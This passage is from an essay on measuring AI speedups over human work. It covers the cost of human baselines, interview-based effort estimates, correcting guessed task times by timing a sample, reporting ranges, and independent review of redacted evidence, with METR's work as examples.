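Evaluators can reasonably object that they can't afford all this. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is more than it would cost to have each of the 110 office tasks in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* attempted once. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to take part.

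Cost is a weaker excuse for poor reporting, because an evaluator who already has the data can state the participants' background, separate guesses from measurements, publish failures and give the date of the counterfactual with almost no new work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough.

When experts are scarce, evaluators can use work that people have already done for other reasons. Hiring tests and contests attract skilled people who want to do well, at no extra cost to evaluators. But evaluators can't choose who takes part, and older results may come from people who used different tools.

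Interviews are another cheap way to estimate human effort, and METR used them for the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the interviews and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6 both put the effort at about 16 hours for each 1% gain. The two contributors interviewed said that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. An estimator who sees only the finished improvements could easily miss that time, so interviews are especially useful for research. They are less precise because people forget, and two contributors may not be typical.

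Human baselines are hardest to measure for tasks that take several weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyzed 96 of METR's tasks with measured human times, and none took people longer than 18.5 hours. For longer tasks, an evaluator can stop people at a fixed limit and report a lower bound on the speedup. If three engineers each work for 40 hours without finishing, and AI completes the project in 5 hours including review, the speedup over each of them is more than 8. This method can't distinguish a speedup of 9 from one of 90. It is also not very informative if the engineers would never have finished because they lacked a necessary skill.

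An evaluator with hundreds of guessed task times can time a random sample of the tasks and use the results to correct the guesses. Suppose the ratio of measured to guessed time varies from task to task with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5. Timing 10 tasks then gives the average error to within a factor of about 1.8, with 95% confidence, and timing 40 gives it to within a factor of 1.3. If the measured times are typically 1.5 times the guesses, the evaluator multiplies all the guesses by 1.5. This improves the estimate of overall speedup, but individual guesses may still be far off. The evaluator also shouldn't apply the correction to tasks much longer than those in the sample, because those guesses may be wrong in a different way.

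If even a sample is too expensive, the evaluator can give a range. With METR's error margin of a factor of four, a guess of 40 hours means 10 to 160 hours, so if AI reliably does the job in 5 hours including review, the speedup is between 2 and 32. This range is too wide to rank two similar models or to show whether a company has crossed a precise safety threshold, but a single figure of 8 would imply precision that the estimate doesn't have. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the measured time horizon of Opus 4.6 from the 14.5 hours he remembered to 8 or 20.

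Companies may also want to keep some of the evidence secret. STREAM lets them withhold sensitive details if they show those details to an independent party, which then confirms in the published report what it has seen. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic's pace of research. Anthropic said it redacted material to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the central estimate, but they know which parts of the assessment they have to take on trust.
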